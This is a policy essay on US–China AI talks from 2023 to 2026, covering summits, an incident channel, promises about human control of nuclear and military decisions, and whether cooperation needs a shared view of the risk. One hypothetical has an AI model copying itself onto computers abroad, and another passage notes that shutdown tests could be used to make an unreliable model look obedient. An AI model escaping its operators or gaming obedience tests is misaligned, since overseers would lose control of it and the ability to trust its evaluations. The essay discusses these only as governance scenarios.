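Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) calls this the first dialogue on AI between the two governments. The officials were to raise areas of concern and explain how each country handled AI risks at home, with particular attention to the safety of advanced systems.

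The meeting produced no joint statement. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The delegations were also badly matched. White House and State Department technology officials led the American side, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese one. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

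Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published nearly the same words, which makes this the clearest joint text of the period. The agreement didn't depend on anyone's estimate of how likely AI is to escape control, because a leader who dismisses that danger can still want to be the person who decides whether to start a nuclear war.

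### Three meetings in 2026

President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments promised a dialogue on AI. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) described the visit as probably the first of four meetings between the leaders that year.

Xi came to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed what each government then published about AI. The two texts match almost clause for clause. Each announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The differences are small but a little revealing:

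| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name for the technology** | Super intelligence, or SI | AI |
| **Status of the dialogue** | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so his administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both countries had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese text published the next day did not use it. This discrepancy makes it hard to be confident that the two governments share an understanding of AI's dangers.

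Neither text defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear how serious an event had to be or what one side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

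Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and warned against having illusions about the two countries' differences.

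Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place that month. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but neither the official Chinese reports of the meeting nor Reuters' report of the interview Bessent gave when he got home mentions a session.

In that interview, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

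These promises differ greatly. The US Navy's Phalanx guns can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without anyone approving the shot. The first version would seem to forbid that, while the other two would not. A commander could also order an attack and let a swarm of drones choose the targets, which would satisfy the third version but not the first.

The Chinese reports contain none of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, with no reference to armed forces. The longer Chinese-language version, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xi seems to have raised AI as a danger, while Trump, at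 least in the Chinese account, seems to have raised it as a business opportunity.

The presidents may have reached the understanding, and China may have preferred not to publicise it. But the promise is unwritten, and only one side has described it, in three different versions, so neither government would have much to appeal to if the other broke it.

### Human control against American leadership

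The leaders' public positions were furthest apart in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump at the White House that their countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as a sign that he still opposed new guardrails. He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

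Each country's position fits its interests, so the difference between them doesn't necessarily show that China had accepted the scientists' warnings and the United States had not. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and limits on the most advanced AI would tend to hold back the leader more than the follower. Beijing also wants Washington to lift its export controls on chips, and it has a better case if it presents itself as a responsible partner. China already makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security, so Xi could call for control without accepting much new regulation at home.

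Not all American officials sounded like Trump, either. Bessent talked about shared risks and testing models before their release, which would be a guardrail if it were mandatory. He saw this as compatible with competition, and argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

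The two leaders agreed on the incident channel anyway, as the model of the two states with different estimates would predict. States don't need to value a pact equally to agree to it if it demands little of them, and a president who thinks AI is mostly an opportunity gives up almost nothing by agreeing to a telephone line.

### What pushed the leaders

Expert warnings probably helped get AI onto the agenda. The September summit followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, and The Business Times described it as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Unofficial talks may have helped earlier. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, five years before the Lima statement. China Daily's *Experts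 chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Brookings was still hosting such discussions in October 2026.

Scientists probably did not determine what the governments agreed, though. They asked for compulsory registration and enforceable limits, and the governments adopted neither. The governments did adopt the phrase "human control", but politicians could probably have thought of that without computer scientists.

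Wider diplomacy explains the form of the 2026 agreements better. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that AI talks took place alongside economic and trade consultations the weekend before the Washington summit, and the treasury secretary led the American side. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the summit's other results, including a two-month extension of the trade truce, Chinese purchases of American coal and a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. CSIS thought Xi wanted to prolong the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue was a friendly gesture that was easy to add to these measures.

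The leaders' own choices also mattered. Bessent said the dialogue began at Trump's direction, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Officials tend to give their president too much credit, but Trump could easily have refused the dialogue, given his statements about guardrails at the time.

Incidents are the hardest cause to assess. The Cuban missile crisis led directly to the 1963 hotline, but the published statements about the AI channel do not link it to any particular event. Washington and Beijing may have been preparing for an accident without having had one first, which would be unusual.

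### How much the promises require

| Date | Promise | What it required | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | One meeting | Whether it took place |
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No known change in either arsenal | Almost nothing |
| May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | A later meeting | Whether it took place |
| September 2026 | A further exchange and an incident channel | One more meeting and somebody to answer messages | Whether the line works, but not whether the rival reports its incidents |
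| November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, in Bessent's account | Depends on which of his versions applies | Almost nothing |

The nuclear promise is the most serious item here, but it probably changed nothing on the American side. A 2022 policy review had already committed the United States to keep a human involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so under it either side could still rely on software to detect incoming missiles. A president with ten minutes to respond might have little other information on which to base the decision.

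Nobody could verify the promise from outside, because a satellite can't show whether a person or a program gave an order. An inspector who read the command software might find out, but might also learn how to disable it, so neither country would allow such an inspection.

That may matter less than it seems, since leaders have their own reasons to keep humans in charge of the decision. But this incentive has limits. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch orders to its missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. It reportedly kept a few officers involved, but its purpose was to make retaliation depend less on the leaders' survival. A country with a smaller arsenal than its rival, such as China, might one day be tempted to do the same.

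The incident channel looks more like the 1963 hotline, but the hotline agreement specified how the line would work, while the new channel has no known staff or procedures. A channel also doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined the US defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

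Even a well-run channel might go unused when it matters. Suppose one country's AI model has copied itself onto computers abroad. Warning the rival would do the country's government 5 units of harm, because it would reveal a failure and perhaps a secret capability. If the model gets out of hand, each country suffers 40 units of harm. The government's experts put the chance of that at 20 percent, or 10 percent with the rival's help. A warning would therefore reduce the government's expected harm by 4 units, less than the 5 it would cause, so the government keeps quiet. But the warning would also reduce the rival's expected harm by 4 units, so the two countries together would be better off with it.

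If the experts think the chance is 40 percent and a warning would halve it, the warning is worth 8, and the government sends it. So expert assessment may matter a good deal for whether anyone uses the channel, even though the leaders could create it without agreeing about the risk. The rival must also believe the message. If it suspects a trick or an attempt to test its defences, it may do nothing.

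The two countries kept competing throughout this period. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging while the dispute over chips remained unresolved. None of the agreements requires either country to train a smaller model, delay a release or give up a weapon, so their depth is close to zero by the standard of Downs and colleagues.

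### Starting small

Some specialists think narrow agreements should come first. Xiao Qian, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, and Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander in the United States have all argued for limited cooperation despite distrust. The general argument is that rivals who distrust each other will refuse a broad treaty, because it would expose too much and rely on promises they can't check. They may still accept arrangements that help each of them whatever the other believes, such as a way to explain that an attack on a power grid came from a runaway program and not from an army.

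The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked without the US and Soviet navies first having to agree about the Cold War. Small agreements also give officials on each side a reason to get to know each other before a crisis.

But with AI, some of the narrow options are less safe than they sound. Exchanging test methods is one of Bessent's main proposals, and a good test of whether a model can break into a water system has to specify what counts as a successful break-in. That specification can help an engineer prevent break-ins, but it can also help someone train a model to carry them out. The two countries could more safely share tests of whether a model obeys an order to stop, although a developer could also use those tests to make an unreliable model look obedient.

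Others put more weight on building shared knowledge. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers of expert meetings, suggests publishing a summary afterwards so that everyone knows experts in both the United States and China are worried. An American official who thinks the Chinese treat AI safety as a trick to slow America down has no reason to offer anything. Evidence that Chinese scientists are sincerely worried might change his mind, though it would be less persuasive if he thought those scientists had no influence on Xi.

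I expect narrow agreements to be possible without a shared assessment, because several now exist, at least on paper. They don't show that deep agreements are possible without one. An agreement to hold back the most capable models would require a far greater sacrifice than setting up a telephone line, and a president who doubts the danger would want a great deal in return.

### Who does the work

The Asia Society, an American institute that studies US–Asian relations, has pointed to a different obstacle: leaders' endorsement achieves little without capable agencies behind it. The record since 2024 mostly supports this. Biden and Xi endorsed the Geneva talks, but the delegations had little to say to each other. The American and Chinese presidents have both backed the 2026 dialogue, but months later nobody had announced who would answer the line.

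The Treasury, which leads for the United States, is also an odd choice for technical work. The Treasury's expertise is in tariffs and sanctions, while the government's main office for testing advanced AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip restrictions. China has spread similar work over several institutes and ministries. To compare test results, the two governments would first have to decide which of their offices should meet, and then let them discuss models that both countries treat as strategic assets.

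Still, weak agencies are partly a symptom of low political interest. The United States found inspectors quickly once Reagan and Gorbachev had a treaty for them to enforce. If the channel is still unstaffed in a year, the simplest explanation will be that neither leader cared whether it was staffed. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing also values the dialogue as a way to develop the technology, so even frequent talks would not necessarily be about safety.

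### What would change the picture

Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they were expected to discuss import duties and the future of the tariff truce. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which may or may not cover AI. Another joint sentence about human control would be very weak evidence on whether rivals need a shared assessment, since they can evidently agree on such sentences without one.

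An agreement that required substantial concessions would be a much better test of whether cooperation depends on a shared assessment. For example, the two governments could let each other's experts test new models before release, or accept a limit on autonomous weapons that makes both of them withdraw something they already use. If they did this while experts were still divided over loss of control and Washington still rejected the scientists' warnings, it would be strong evidence that a shared assessment is not necessary. The evidence would be stronger still if the governments had plainly signed for different reasons, such as China wanting chips and the United States wanting to stop cyberattacks.

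The claim would gain support if years of friendly summits produced only more dialogues, and then a demanding agreement quickly followed new evidence that convinced most experts and both governments that loss of control was likely. An agreement that followed an accident would be harder to interpret, because the accident might frighten leaders into a deal before experts had worked out what happened. Its terms would suggest that scientific findings mattered if they targeted the particular failure scientists had identified, but not if politicians could have written them without those findings.

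If the United States and China keep failing to agree on limits to AI, that alone would not show whether cooperation requires scientific consensus. They might be failing because they disagree about the danger, because they can't verify promises about software, or because each hopes to win the AI race. Better verification would help distinguish these explanations. If engineers found a reliable way to monitor a rival's data centres, and the governments then agreed to limits without changing their minds about the risk, the case would resemble the 1963 test ban. If both governments could verify compliance and accepted the scientists' warnings but still refused limits, the race would be the most likely reason.
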